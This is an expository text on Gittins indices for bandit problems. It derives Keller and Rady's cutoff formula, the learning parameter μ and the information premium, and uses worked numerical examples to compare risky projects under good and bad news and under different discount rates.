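In their 2010 model, Keller and Rady solve the problem with a Bellman equation, which sets the value of the current position equal to the payoff now plus the expected change in value. Let u(p) be the value of choosing optimally between the risky arm and a safe payoff s, expressed per unit of time. At beliefs where the risky arm is the better choice,

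r·u(p) = r·m(p) + λ(p)·[u(j(p)) − u(p)] − (λ1 − λ0)·p(1 − p)·u′(p).

Here m(p) = p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0 is the expected payoff, λ(p) = pλ1 + (1 − p)λ0 is the rate at which the firm expects successes, and j(p) = λ1p/λ(p) is the belief just after a success. The first term on the right is the current payoff, the second is the expected gain from a success, and the third is the loss from the belief falling when no success comes.

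One solution is u(p) = m(p), the value of using the risky arm for ever. The rest of the value comes from the option to quit. Keller and Rady look for it in the form

C·(1 − p)·[(1 − p)/p]^μ,

with constants C and μ still to be found. The factor 1 − p appears because the option to quit is worth something only if the arm is bad. To test this guess, one needs to know how the expression changes:

- A success multiplies it by (λ0/λ(p))·(λ0/λ1)^μ.
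- Its slope is −(μ + p)/[p(1 − p)] times its value.

Inserting both in the Bellman equation, without the payoff term, gives

r = λ0(λ0/λ1)^μ − λ(p) + (λ1 − λ0)(μ + p).

Since λ(p) = λ0 + (λ1 − λ0)p, the belief cancels, which confirms that the guess was right. What remains is an equation for μ alone:

r + λ0 − μ(λ1 − λ0) = λ0(λ0/λ1)^μ.

As μ rises, the left side falls in a straight line and the right side falls along a curve that flattens out. They cross at exactly one positive μ, which lies between r/(λ1 − λ0) and (r + λ0)/(λ1 − λ0). There is no formula for the crossing point, but it is quick to find with a calculator. With r = 0.1, λ1 = 1 and λ0 = 0.5, the bounds are 0.2 and 1.2. At μ = 0.48, the left side is 0.3600 and the right side is 0.3585. At μ = 0.5, they are 0.3500 and 0.3536, so the solution is about 0.486.

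Two further conditions determine C and the cutoff belief p*. Value matching requires u(p*) = s, since at the cutoff the firm is about to take the safe payoff. Smooth pasting requires u′(p*) = 0, so that the value curve meets the flat line at s without a kink. This is the condition for choosing the cutoff as well as possible: if the curves met at an angle, moving the cutoff slightly would raise the value. Together the conditions give

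s = m(p*) + (m1 − m0)·p*(1 − p*)/(μ + p*).

The index at a belief p is the safe payoff for which p is the cutoff. Replacing s by G(p) and p* by p therefore gives the index:

G(p) = m(p) + (m1 − m0)·p(1 − p)/(μ + p).

This is the formula from the beginning in a different arrangement, with the information premium as a separate term. For A the premium is 10 × 0.21/0.4 = 5.25. Solving for the belief instead gives Keller and Rady's cutoff for a single player,

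p* = μ(s − m0) / [(μ + 1)(m1 − s) + μ(s − m0)].

(A team that shares all its information uses the same formula, but calculates μ with r divided by the number of members.)

Suppose each success pays 10, so m1 = 10 and m0 = 5 in the example, and the safe payoff is 7. A myopic firm would quit at a belief of 0.4, but the optimal cutoff is 0.18. A firm that starts at 0.4 quits after 2.2 units of time without a success, and a success just before that point would raise the belief to 0.30.

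The parameter μ also has a direct interpretation. Suppose the firm uses the arm until the odds have fallen to 1/k of their starting value. If the arm is bad, the expected discount factor at that moment is k^(−μ). If the arm is good, successes delay that moment, so the expected factor is only k^(−(1+μ)). For a very small fall in the odds, the discounted times spent on a good and a bad arm are therefore in the proportion 1 + μ to μ, which are the weights in the formula for G(p).

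The table shows how quickly the index falls as bad arms succeed more often. In every row r = 0.1, λ1 = 1, p = 0.3, m1 = 10 and m0 = 0. The payoffs m1 and m0 can stay fixed as λ0 rises if each success pays more and the arm has a running cost. For example, with λ0 = 0.5 each success pays 20 and the arm costs 10 per unit of time.

| Rate of successes on a bad arm (λ0) | Learning parameter μ | Index |
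|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 8.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 7.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 5.67 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 4.25 | 3.46 |

When bad arms succeed half as often as good ones, the premium is about half as large as with conclusive news. When they succeed 90% as often, the premium almost disappears, because the firm needs a long record to tell the two types apart.

### Inconclusive bad news

The method used in the previous case fails when good arms also break down, but less often than bad ones (λ0 > λ1 > 0), although the two cases look like mirror images.

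With good news, the belief declines gradually to the cutoff, and the firm quits exactly there. With bad news, the belief can cross the cutoff only by jumping, and how far below the cutoff it lands depends on where it was before the jump. An optimistic firm will therefore continue after one breakdown, while a less optimistic firm will quit.

Smooth pasting also fails. In the example with costs of 2 and 8, the expected cost rises linearly with the probability of a bad machine, with a slope of 5, until that probability reaches 0.4, and is then constant at 2. Keller and Rady explain the kink by looking at a user who has just switched to the safe machine. Returning briefly to the risky one would teach this user nothing useful, because a failure would make the user more pessimistic, and the slight optimism gained from seeing no failure wouldn't be enough to change the user's choice. At the cutoff,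 however, the benefit of learning must cover the extra expected cost of the risky machine. The benefit therefore jumps from zero to a positive amount, which requires a jump in the slope of the value function. With good news there is no such jump, because a single success can carry a pessimistic firm back across the cutoff.

For inconclusive breakdowns, Keller and Rady prove that the optimal policy still has a single cutoff, which is determined by requiring the value to be continuous at that point. They also give a bound based on a user who quits at the first breakdown. This user spends 1/(r + λ1) of discounted time on a good arm and 1/(r + λ0) on a bad one, which corresponds to μ = (r + λ1)/(λ0 − λ1) in the index formula. The best policy does better, since an optimistic user should tolerate one breakdown.

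Keller and Rady write that the cutoff has no closed form in this case. But calculating the index doesn't require the whole value function, only the discounted time that the firm spends on each type of arm if it starts at belief p and quits when the belief first drops below p. Insurance mathematicians have solved the same problem for a company that starts with no reserves, collects premiums at a constant rate, pays claims at random moments and is ruined when its reserves first become negative. Here the logarithm of the odds takes the place of the reserves, rising at rate λ0 − λ1 and falling by ln(λ0/λ1) at each breakdown.

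The solution uses the fact that a random record of breakdowns is just as likely when one reads it backwards. The chance that the odds have never been below their starting value up to time t is therefore the same as the chance that, at time t, they are at their highest value so far. The odds reach new highs only by sliding, never by jumping, so the expected discount factor is again a simple power. Adding up over time, the firm spends 1/[(λ0 − λ1)μ] of discounted time on a good arm and 1/[(λ0 − λ1)(1 + μ)] on a bad one, where μ is the positive solution of

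r + λ1 − μ(λ0 − λ1) = λ1(λ1/λ0)^μ.

The times are again in the proportion 1 + μ to μ, so the formula for G(p) still holds. The equation for μ is the good-news equation with the two rates exchanged. An arm that breaks down at rate 0.5 if good and 1 if bad has the same μ, 0.486, as an arm that succeeds at rate 1 if good and 0.5 if bad. With payoffs of 10 and 0 and a belief of 0.3, its index is 5.67, whereas quitting at the first breakdown gives a ratio of 4.40.

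Calculating the value of the whole problem remains harder with bad news. A firm that wants only to choose between arms doesn't need it.

### Other kinds of news and other priors

The formula for G(p) also applies to evidence other than Poisson events. Cohen and Solan (2014), in *Bandit Problems with Lévy Processes*, let the risky arm's payoffs follow any of a large class of Lévy processes, the continuous-time counterparts of random walks. These can combine a steady drift, continuous random noise and jumps of many sizes. Their cutoff has the same form as Keller and Rady's, so G(p) still depends on how the firm learns only through μ, and on the payoffs only through their expected values.

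Each kind of news adds a term to the equation for μ. Jumps of a given size that arrive at rates λ1 and λ0 contribute

μ(λ1 − λ0) − λ0[1 − (λ0/λ1)^μ].

A continuous flow contributes ½μ(μ + 1)(d/σ)² if its noise has standard deviation σ and its drift is higher by d on a good arm. The terms must add up to r. For conclusive good news the only term is μλ, which gives μ = r/λ again. If A paid a noisy continuous flow with d = 10 and σ = 10 instead of lump sums, the equation would be ½μ(μ + 1) = 0.1, so μ would be 0.17 and A's index would be 7.46 instead of 8.25.

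Cohen and Solan assume that jumps of every size are at least as frequent on a good arm as on a bad one, so their theorem doesn't cover breakdowns, where a jump is bad news.

All of these results assume that an arm has only two possible types, but often the firm has no particular pair of rates in mind. A seller may expect a new product to sell about once a week but think any rate from nearly zero to five a week is possible. The standard way to describe such beliefs is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which has mean a/b. Each event raises a by 1, and each unit of time in use raises b by 1. The state of the arm is now two numbers rather than one, and the formula for G(p) no longer applies.

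Ding and Ryzhov (2013), in *Optimal Learning with Non-Gaussian Rewards*, developed a numerical method for this case. They fix a safe payoff R and look for the boundary between the states where the decision-maker should continue and those where it should quit. Every state on the boundary has index R, so finding the index of a particular state means searching for the R whose boundary passes through it. They have not proved in general that their equation for the boundary has a solution, but their numerical solutions behave as expected.

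Ding and Ryzhov start the calculation with the rule of using the arm for a fixed time, then either quitting or staying for ever, depending on the mean at that moment. Any stopping rule gives a lower bound on the index, so this one also gives a quick estimate by hand. Suppose a = b = 1, each event pays 1, and r = 0.1, so the expected payoff is 1. If the firm watches the arm for 0.3 units of time and stays only if it has seen at least two events, the ratio of expected discounted payoff to expected discounted time is 1.98. The index is at least this high, nearly twice the expected payoff.

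### Checking a result

Mistakes in these calculations usually come from mixing units of time or using the wrong value of μ. Several properties of the formula help catch them.

- **Range.** The index must lie between the expected payoff and m1. It is equal to both when p = 1, and it is m0 when p = 0, since there is then nothing left to learn.
- **Units.** Changing the unit of time from years to months divides r and the arrival rates by 12 and leaves μ unchanged. If μ changes, one of the rates is still in the old unit.
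- **Constant payoffs.** Adding the same amount to m1 and m0 must raise the index by exactly that amount. If A costs 1 per unit of time to run, its payoffs are 9 and −1, and its index falls from 8.25 to 7.25.
- **The right solution for μ.** With inconclusive news, the equation for μ also has a negative solution, about −1.35 in the example with rates 1 and 0.5, which has no meaning here. The positive one must be at least r divided by the difference between the rates. That is the value μ would have if the firm could tell which events were the extra ones that only one type of arm produces.
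- **Other stopping rules.** No rule can have a ratio above the index. For instance, the three-unit trial of A gives 6.14, well below 8.25.
- **Limits.** As μ grows, because the firm is impatient or news is slow, the index must approach the expected payoff. As μ approaches zero, it must approach m1, however small p is, provided it isn't zero. With r = 10, A's index is 3.20, and with r = 0.001 it is 9.98.

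## Ranking two risky arms by payoff and speed of learning

The firm should start with A, because A's index is 8.25 and B's is 7.5. A's expected payoff is only half of B's, but its information premium is larger, at 5.25 against 1.5.

### Where the premium comes from

The premium, (m1 − m0)·p(1 − p)/(μ + p), exists because good arms get more time than bad ones. In the proportions behind the index formula, a bad arm gets μ units of discounted time and a good arm gets 1 + μ. The firm then expects to spend μ + p on the arm and to earn μ·m(p) + p·m1, where m(p) is the expected payoff. This exceeds what it would earn at m(p) throughout by p·(m1 − m(p)), which equals (m1 − m0)·p(1 − p). Dividing this difference by the expected time, μ + p, gives the premium.

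This surplus is 2.1 for A and 2.4 for B, but the firm earns A's in 0.4 units of time and needs 1.6 units to earn B's.

*The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) calls the premium the learning component and attributes it to uncertainty about an arm and the possibility of resolving that uncertainty by using the arm. In the formula, p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty and μ measures how slowly using the arm resolves it. The table shows both effects for m1 = 10 and m0 = 0.

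| Belief p | Expected payoff | Premium if μ = 0.1 (like A) | Premium if μ = 1 (like B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.17 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 5.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 3.43 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The premium is zero when the firm is certain either way. Setting its derivative to zero shows that it peaks at

p = √(μ(1 + μ)) − μ,

where it equals (m1 − m0)(1 − 2p). For μ = 1 the peak is at a belief of 0.41, with a premium of 1.7. For μ = 0.1 it is at 0.23, with a premium of 5.4. The peak always lies below one half, where uncertainty is greatest, because a trial of a doubtful arm usually ends early and so takes up little time. The faster the arm teaches, the stronger this effect. A fast arm with only a 5% chance of being good has an index of 3.67, more than seven times its expected payoff.

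### A short rule for conclusive news

When a single event settles an arm's type and a bad arm pays nothing, one can rank arms without calculating the full index. With μ = r/λ and m0 = 0, the index is

G = m1·(r + λ)p/(r + λp).

The denominator equals r(1 − p) + (r + λ)p. Dividing top and bottom by 1 − p gives

G = m1·x/(r + x), where x = (r + λ)·p/(1 − p).

The index rises with x. If two arms have the same m1, the firm should therefore use the one with the higher value of (r + λ) times the odds. This value is 1.1 × 0.43 = 0.47 for A and 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 for B.

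The fraction x/(r + x) is the expected discount factor at the first event of a Poisson process with rate x. An arm is therefore worth as much as a guaranteed payoff of m1 per unit of time that begins at that event, after a random wait with mean 1/x. The wait averages about 2.1 units of time for A and 3.3 for B.

Under this rule, at a belief of 0.3, A goes first as long as a good A produces payoffs at a rate above 0.6 per unit of time. At a rate of 0.5, B would go first, even though the player would still learn about A five times as fast as about B.

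Conclusive bad news gives the same μ, so the rule also covers a drug that a breakdown would prove bad, and it can compare such a drug with one that a cure would prove good. The rule also holds when m0 is not zero, provided it is the same for both arms. For inconclusive news, r(1 + 1/μ) replaces r + λ, so the general rule for arms with equal payoffs is to rank them by (1 + 1/μ) times the odds.

If learning is also equally fast on both arms, they differ only in their odds, and the myopic choice is optimal. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) gives conditions under which the myopic choice remains optimal for arms whose hidden state can change over time, as long as all the arms have the same rewards and produce observations in the same way. A and B do not produce observations in the same way, so this result does not apply to them.

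### How impatience reverses the order

The rule adds the discount rate r to the arrival rate λ. When r is small, r + λ is about ten times as large for A as for B, which more than offsets B's better odds, so A ranks first. When r is much larger than both arrival rates, r + λ is nearly the same for both arms, and B's better odds put it first.

| Discount rate r | Index of A | Index of B |
|---|---|---|
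| 0.01 | 9.77 | 9.43 |
| 0.1 | 8.25 | 7.50 |
| 0.26 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| 1 | 4.62 | 6.23 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 6.02 |

The two arms tie when (r + 1) × 0.43 = (r + 0.1) × 1.5, which gives r = 0.26, or an average horizon of just under four units of time. A firm with a shorter horizon should start with B. Both sides of the equation are linear in r and cross only once, so with equal payoffs the order can reverse at most once as the firm becomes less patient.

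The ranking reverses at some discount rate only if one arm has the better odds and the other has the higher product of λ and the odds. If B paid every two units of time on average instead of every ten, its product would be 0.75, compared with 0.43 for A, and the firm would try B first at any discount rate.

At r = 0.01 the indices are close together because both approach m1. A very patient firm loses little by starting with the wrong arm if it eventually tries the other one.

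### Arms with different prizes

If good arms pay different amounts, x is not enough to rank them, and the firm has to compare m1·x/(r + x) across arms. A very patient firm ranks arms by m1, and a very impatient one by p·m1. As patience varies between these extremes, the order can change twice.

Suppose a good B pays 10.5 per unit of time instead of 10. At r = 0.01, B has the higher index, 9.90 to 9.77, because the firm has time to find out which arms are good and a good B pays more. At r = 0.1, A has the higher index, 8.25 to 7.88. At r = 1, B's is higher again. Equating the two indices gives a quadratic equation in r with roots at about 0.015 and 0.185, and the firm tries A first only when r is between them. If a good B paid 11, the indices would be equal at r = 0.1.

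The premium is also larger for arms that are less likely to be good but pay more if they are. The next table compares arms that all have an expected payoff of 3, pay nothing if bad, and have μ = 0.1.

| Belief p | Payoff if good (m1) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4.71 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 8.25 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 16.5 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 30 |

With m0 = 0, the index is the expected payoff times (1 + μ)/(μ + p), a factor that can never exceed 1 + 1/μ, or 1 + λ/r for conclusive news. The factor is at most 11 at μ = 0.1 but at most 2 at B's μ. An arm as slow as B is therefore not worth trying if its expected payoff is less than half of what the firm could get for certain elsewhere, however large its prize.

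### When the payments are the news

On many arms, the payments themselves are the evidence. If each success pays h on average, then m1 = λh, so λ affects the index through both the payoff and the speed of learning.

Doubling the size of A's payments doubles its index, from 8.25 to 16.5. Doubling their frequency instead raises the index to 18, because the firm also learns twice as fast. B's index rises to 15 if its payments double in size and to 16.4 if they double in frequency. For both projects, the faster learning adds about 9%.

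Two arms with the same payment per success and the same expected payoff can therefore have very different indices. Suppose an arm pays 10 per success, is good with probability 0.6, and when good succeeds on average once every two units of time. Its expected payoff is 3, the same as A's, but its index is 4.5, just over half of A's, because it is worth less than A when good and takes longer to identify as good.

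If a bad arm also succeeds occasionally, as in Keller and Rady's 2010 model, then m0 = λ0h. A higher λ0 raises a bad arm's payoff but makes the arm harder to recognize as bad. In the following table, each success pays 10, good arms succeed at rate 1, the belief is 0.3 and r = 0.1.

| Rate of successes on a bad arm (λ0) | Expected payoff | Information premium | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.25 | 8.25 |
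| 0.25 | 4.75 | 3.02 | 7.77 |
| 0.5 | 6.50 | 1.34 | 7.84 |
| 0.75 | 8.25 | 0.31 | 8.56 |

From the first row to the second, the expected payoff rises by more than half, but the index falls. The firm prefers an arm that pays nothing when it is bad to one that pays 2.5, because the extra payments look just like those of a good arm. The firm would use the first arm before a rival arm with an index of 8, but not the second arm. The higher payoff outweighs the loss of information only when bad arms succeed much more often.

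An arm's news can differ from its payoffs. *Bandit Problems with Lévy Payoff Processes* (Cohen and Solan, 2009) analyzes an arm that produces three streams. The decision-maker observes the first and receives its payoffs, observes the second but receives no payoffs from it, and receives payoffs from the third without observing them. The index still depends only on the expected payoffs and μ.

So m1 and m0 should include everything that pays, and μ should include everything the firm can observe. Suppose a good B also passes a laboratory test at rate 0.4, and a bad B never passes it. The test pays nothing, but it raises the rate of conclusive news from 0.1 to 0.5, which raises B's index from 7.5 to 9 and puts it ahead of A. B overtakes A once its total rate of conclusive news exceeds 0.214, so a test that a good B passes about once every nine units of time would be enough.

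### Comparing the news alone

If two arms have the same belief, m1 and m0, and differ only in their news, the one with the lower μ has the higher index. Cohen and Solan show that, when events are good news, μ rises with the discount rate and with the frequency of events on a bad arm, and falls with their frequency on a good arm.

An arm that produces news more often does not always allow faster learning. Arm C produces conclusive good news at rate 0.3. Arm D succeeds at rate 1 if good and at rate 0.5 if bad. At a belief of 0.3, the firm expects 0.65 successes per unit of time on D and only 0.09 on C. But learning is faster on C, where μ is 0.33, than on D, where it is 0.486. With payoffs of 10 and 0, the index is 6.32 for C and 5.67 for D, so the firm should try C first.

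The rate of conclusive news that would give the same μ is r/μ, and it puts all kinds of news on one scale. For D at r = 0.1 this rate is 0.206, so D's ambiguous successes are worth as much to the firm as conclusive news that arrives about once every five units of time.

This equivalent rate depends on patience, which is easy to overlook. The table shows it for D.

| Discount rate r | Conclusive rate equivalent to D's news |
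|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.153 |
| 0.1 | 0.206 |
| 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| very high | close to 0.5 |

C therefore ranks first if r is below 0.53, and D ranks first if r is higher. A success on D doubles the odds that it is good, so a firm that was about to quit will keep the arm for at least 1.4 more units of time, until silence has brought the odds back down. If the firm's horizon is shorter than that, it makes no difference whether the success was proof. What matters then is how many more successes per unit of time a good arm has than a bad one, which is 0.5 on D and 0.3 on C. For a patient firm, false alarms (successes on a bad arm) also matter. On a bad D, the logarithm of the odds falls by 0.5 per unit of time through silence and rises by 0.347 on average through successes. The net decline of 0.153 is the rate in the first row.

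### Blackwell's order

The reversal between C and D raises the question of when one kind of news is better regardless of patience or payoffs. David Blackwell answered this question for one-time decisions in the early 1950s. In this literature, an experiment is any source of signals whose probabilities depend on the unknown state. *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems* (Renou and Venel, 2024) recounts Blackwell's result that one experiment is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. The second is a garbling if someone who sees the first signal could reproduce the second by adding random noise, without knowing the state.

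The theorem's logic can be used to rank arms by index. Suppose the news from arm E is a garbling of the news from arm C, and the two arms have the same belief and the same values of m1 and m0. A firm using C could simulate E's news from C's and follow the stopping rule that is best for E. It would then spend the same time on good arms and on bad arms as it would with E, and earn the same ratio of payoff to time. C's index is therefore at least as high as E's.

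Yao (2006), in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*, uses this argument for arms whose payoffs are normally distributed around an unknown mean. Adding mean-zero noise to every observation doesn't change the expected payoffs, and any stopping rule based on the noisy observations is a randomized rule based on the original ones, so more noise can never raise the index.

The argument requires the firm to produce the artificial news as it goes along. This is simple with Poisson news, because the firm can ignore some events at random and add fake ones. Adding fake events at rate 0.5 to an arm with conclusive good news at rate 0.5 makes it look just like D, with successes at rate 1 if the arm is good and 0.5 if it is bad. So conclusive news at a rate of 0.5 or more is better than D's news for any firm. This agrees with the table, where the equivalent rate never quite reaches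 0.5.

Blackwell's order doesn't rank C and D. Adding noise to C's news at rate 0.3 can't reproduce D's, because a period without news lowers the odds faster on D than on C. Adding noise to D's news can't reproduce C's either, because D's news is never conclusive.

Blackwell's order leaves many other pairs unranked. Renou and Venel cite an example by Lehmann in which two instruments measure an unknown quantity. The first instrument's error is uniformly distributed between −1/3 and 1/3, and the second's between −1/2 and 1/2. The order does not rank them, although one would expect the first to be better for every purpose.

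The index can rank such pairs because it concerns only the decision whether to keep using an arm. If conclusive good news arrives at a rate below 0.153, D has the lower μ at every discount rate, although Blackwell's order does not rank the two. Blackwell's order also does not rank conclusive good news and conclusive bad news that arrive at the same rate, since good news can prove only that an arm is good and bad news only that it is bad, but their indices are equal at every discount rate.

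### Orders that rank more pairs

Renou and Venel extend Blackwell's theorem to repeated decisions with discounted payoffs. They begin with signals that arrive whatever the decision-maker does. In one example, there are two equally weighted periods and two equally likely states. One source is silent in the first period and reveals the state in the second. The other gives only a first-period hint that is right with probability 7/12. The first source is better in every repeated decision problem. In general, the better source must be more informative on average, with each period weighted by its discount factor, but not necessarily in every period.

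This doesn't carry over directly to arms, because the firm controls the flow of information. If it stops using an arm, the later signals never come. Renou and Venel treat this case too, and illustrate it with two sources that deliver the same report at different times. Write α1 and α2 for the probabilities that the first source delivers it in the first and second periods, β1 and β2 for those of the second source, and δ2 for the weight of the second period. If nothing the decision-maker does affects the arrival times, the first source is better when

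α1 + δ2α2 ≥ β1 + δ2β2.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6 for the first source and 0.4 and 0.15 for the second. With δ2 = 0.5, the sums are 0.5 for the first source and 0.475 for the second, so the first is better. With δ2 = 0.25, they are 0.35 and 0.44, so the second is better.

If the decision-maker's actions affect α2 and β2, the inequality must hold for every action. Suppose one action is to switch the source off after the first period, which makes both α2 and β2 zero. The condition then also requires α1 ≥ β1, which the first source fails at any discount rate. A source that is more thorough but slower is therefore not better in every problem if the decision-maker might stop using it early. Ranking by the index is less demanding because it requires a comparison only at the firm's own discount rate and only for the problem of when to quit.

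In continuous time, the counterpart of the inequality's left side is the expected discount factor when conclusive news arrives. If such news arrives at rate λ whether the arm is good or bad, this factor is λ/(r + λ) = 1/(1 + μ), which is 0.91 for a rate like A's and 0.5 for a rate like B's.

Kim and Obara (2026), in *Weighted Garbling*, relax Blackwell's order in another direction. They reweight the signals of the better experiment before adding noise, with weights that can't depend on the state. With two possible states and finitely many signals, this reduces to comparing the most extreme beliefs that each experiment can produce. In one of their examples, one test always gives an answer and is right two times in three, while another gives no answer half the time but is right three times in four when it gives one. The second test ranks higher. It may still be worth less in a single decision,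 but Kim and Obara show that it is always worth at least 75% as much as the first.

They also prove that the higher-ranked experiment is better in certain problems where the decision-maker can repeat the experiment many times before making one irreversible choice. In these problems the state keeps changing and waiting does not reduce the decision-maker's payoff. Neither is true of the firm's projects, and the result does not imply an index ranking.

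An arm F that proves its type, whether good or bad, at rate 0.05 is a counterexample. Its news ranks above D's in the weighted order because it can produce certainty in both directions. But μ is 2 for F, and with a belief of 0.3 and payoffs of 10 and 0, its index is 3.91, compared with D's 5.67. Greater patience doesn't raise F's index above D's, because the conclusive rate equivalent to D's news is above 0.15 at every discount rate. F's index is lower because of the time the firm would have to spend on a bad arm while waiting for proof.

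### Arms about which less is known

So far, each arm has had only two possible types. When an arm could have any payoff rate, two arms can have the same expected payoff and produce the same kind of news but differ in how much the firm already knows about them. Gittins and Wang proved that the arm with the more uncertain payoff rate has the larger premium when payoffs are either successes or failures, or are normally distributed, and they obtained similar results in other cases.

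*Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (Yu, 2011) extended this to a broad class of arms that includes Poisson arms with a gamma prior. The prior's parameters, a and b, act like a record of a events in b periods. Yu showed that multiplying both by the same number above 1 can only lower the index. For example, an arm with a record of one event in one period has a higher index than an arm with ten events in ten periods, although both have an expected rate of 1.

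Yu's proof depends on two facts. First, the value of the problem is a convex function of the arm's expected payoff. Good results raise the value by more than equally bad results reduce it, because the decision-maker can leave a disappointing arm. Second, the next observation can move the estimate further when less is known about the arm. After one event in one period, seeing three events in the next period raises the estimate from 1 to 2. After ten events in ten periods, the same three events raise it only to 1.18. Because the value is convex, a wider spread of future estimates around the same average is worth more.

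For normal arms, Yao quotes an approximation to the premium by Brezzi and Lai. Suppose r = 0.1, an arm's payoff accumulates continuously with noise of standard deviation 1, and the firm's prior for the arm's average payoff is normal. The approximate premium is then 0.59 if the prior variance is 1, 0.12 if it is 0.1, and 0.022 if it is 0.01. For small variances, the premium is the variance divided by √(2r).

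The two-type formula agrees when the types are close together. If the payoff is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below its average, the variance is again 0.01 and the premium is again 0.022. With a variance of 1, a two-type arm has a premium of 0.91 instead of 0.59, so the variance predicts the premium well only when the news is weak.

If two normal arms also differ in how noisy their payoffs are, Yao's results imply that the arm with the higher prior variance has at least as large a premium, provided its signal-to-noise ratio (prior variance divided by noise variance) is no lower than the other arm's. If one arm has the higher prior variance and the other the higher ratio, comparing their premiums requires a calculation.

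In all of these results, the favored arm's expected payoff is at least as high as the other arm's. We therefore can't use them to rank A and B, where the arm with the higher premium has the lower expected payoff, or Weber's two drugs, where the less tested one had the lower expected success rate.

Yu's comparison of indices holds under a range of discounting schemes when the alternative is a safe arm. When both arms are uncertain, it determines which to use first only under geometric discounting, because no index is generally optimal otherwise. Donald Berry conjectured in 1972 that the less-known of two arms with equal expected payoffs should also go first when there is a fixed number of equally weighted trials, each of which succeeds or fails. The conjecture was still open when Yu wrote, and Yao had suggested a similar one for normal arms.

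## Which arm is used when, as news comes or fails to come

The firm starts with A because A's index is 8.25 and B's is 7.5. Its next choice depends on the news, which changes its beliefs and therefore the indices. Suppose the firm also has a safe arm that pays 5 per unit of time, so it will give up on any project whose index falls to 5.

### Good news: one project, then both, then neither

A's index falls as long as A pays nothing, while B's stays at 7.5 because the firm is not using B. Since a good A and a good B both pay 10, the two indices are equal when (r + λ) times the odds is the same for both arms. This product is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 for B, and A reaches it when its odds fall to 0.3/1.1 = 0.273, a belief of 0.214. The fall from odds of 0.429 takes ln(0.429/0.273) = 0.45 units of time.

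There is an 11% chance that A pays during this time, in which case the firm stays with A forever. Otherwise the two projects are tied. Working on only one of them without news would push its index below the other's, so the firm has to divide its effort to keep the indices equal as they fall.

To find the division, let k be A's share of the effort. Without a payment, the logarithm of A's odds falls at rate kλ_A and the logarithm of B's at rate (1 − k)λ_B. The tie lasts only if the ratio of the odds stays constant, so these rates must be equal:

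kλ_A = (1 − k)λ_B, which gives k = λ_B/(λ_A + λ_B).

The firm divides its effort in inverse proportion to the arrival rates. A's share is 0.1/1.1, or 1/11, so the firm spends one day on A for every ten on B.

| Time without a payment | A's share of effort from then on | Belief about A | Belief about B | Index of A | Index of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 0.300 | 0.600 | 8.25 | 7.50 |
| 0.45 | 1/11 | 0.214 | 0.600 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
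| 5 | 1/11 | 0.153 | 0.498 | 6.65 | 6.65 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 0.103 | 0.386 | 5.57 | 5.57 |
| 12.5 | none | 0.083 | 0.333 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

After about 12.5 units of time, the common index reaches 5 and the firm abandons both projects at once. By then it has spent 1.55 units on A and 11 on B, so A, which ranked first, has received only about an eighth of the effort. The firm keeps A until its expected payoff falls to 0.83, much lower than the 3.33 at which it drops B.

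The firm abandons both projects with a probability of about 0.46. Its belief in a project doesn't change on average, and its belief in A starts at 0.3 and ends at either 1 or 0.083, so the chance of ending at 0.083 must be (1 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.083) = 0.764. For B, the chance of ending at 0.333 is (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.6. The chance that neither project pays in time is the product, 0.764 × 0.6. Both projects are bad with probability 0.28, so with the remaining probability of 0.18 the firm settles for the safe arm although at least one project is good.

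Following the index is worth 6.67 per unit of time. A firm that used A until it reached its cutoff and only then started B would get 6.60, and one that began with B in the same way would get 6.48. With only B and the safe arm, the firm would get 6.33, and with only A and the safe arm, 5.72. Most of the gain comes from having a second project, and the rest from using the two in the right order.

The safe payoff determines when the firm stops trying the risky arms, but not the order in which it tries them. If the safe payoff were 8 instead of 5, the firm would try A for 0.16 units of time, give up at a belief of 0.27 and never try B.

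The split is constant only because the payoffs are equal. With conclusive good news and m0 = 0, the index of an arm used full-time falls at rate λG(1 − G/m1), and the shares must be inversely proportional to these rates to keep the two indices equal. If a good B paid 11, A's share would be 11.3% at a common index of 7.5 and 9.8% at an index of 5. When payoffs are equal but successes are inconclusive, λ1 − λ0 replaces λ in the sharing rule. A success then raises one arm's index above the other's, and the firm uses only that arm until its index, falling in the absence of further successes, returns to the other's level.

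### Bad news: the leader pulls away

Now suppose that every project pays a steady 10, but a bad one also breaks down, and its losses cancel its earnings on average. A bad A breaks down about once per unit of time and loses 10 each time. A bad B breaks down about once every ten units and loses 100. The beliefs are still 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B. Conclusive good and bad news give the same μ, so the indices are still 8.25 for A and 7.5 for B.

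The firm again starts with A, but now it becomes more confident in A the longer no news comes. After one unit of time without a breakdown, its belief that A is good is 0.54 and A's index is 9.28. After three units, the index is 9.90. B's index stays at 7.5, so the firm keeps A until it breaks down. If A is good, the firm never tries B. If A is bad, it breaks down after one unit of time on average, and the firm switches to B and keeps it unless it breaks down too.

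| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the firm ends up with A | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Chance that it ends up with B | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Chance that it ends up with the safe arm | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Chance that it never tries B | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Value of the whole problem | 6.67 | 7.45 |

With bad news, the firm takes the safe arm only if both projects are bad, because it never has a reason to quit a good project. That makes the whole problem worth more, although both indices are the same as before. The index determines which arm the firm should use now, but not how long the firm will keep using it or how much it will earn.

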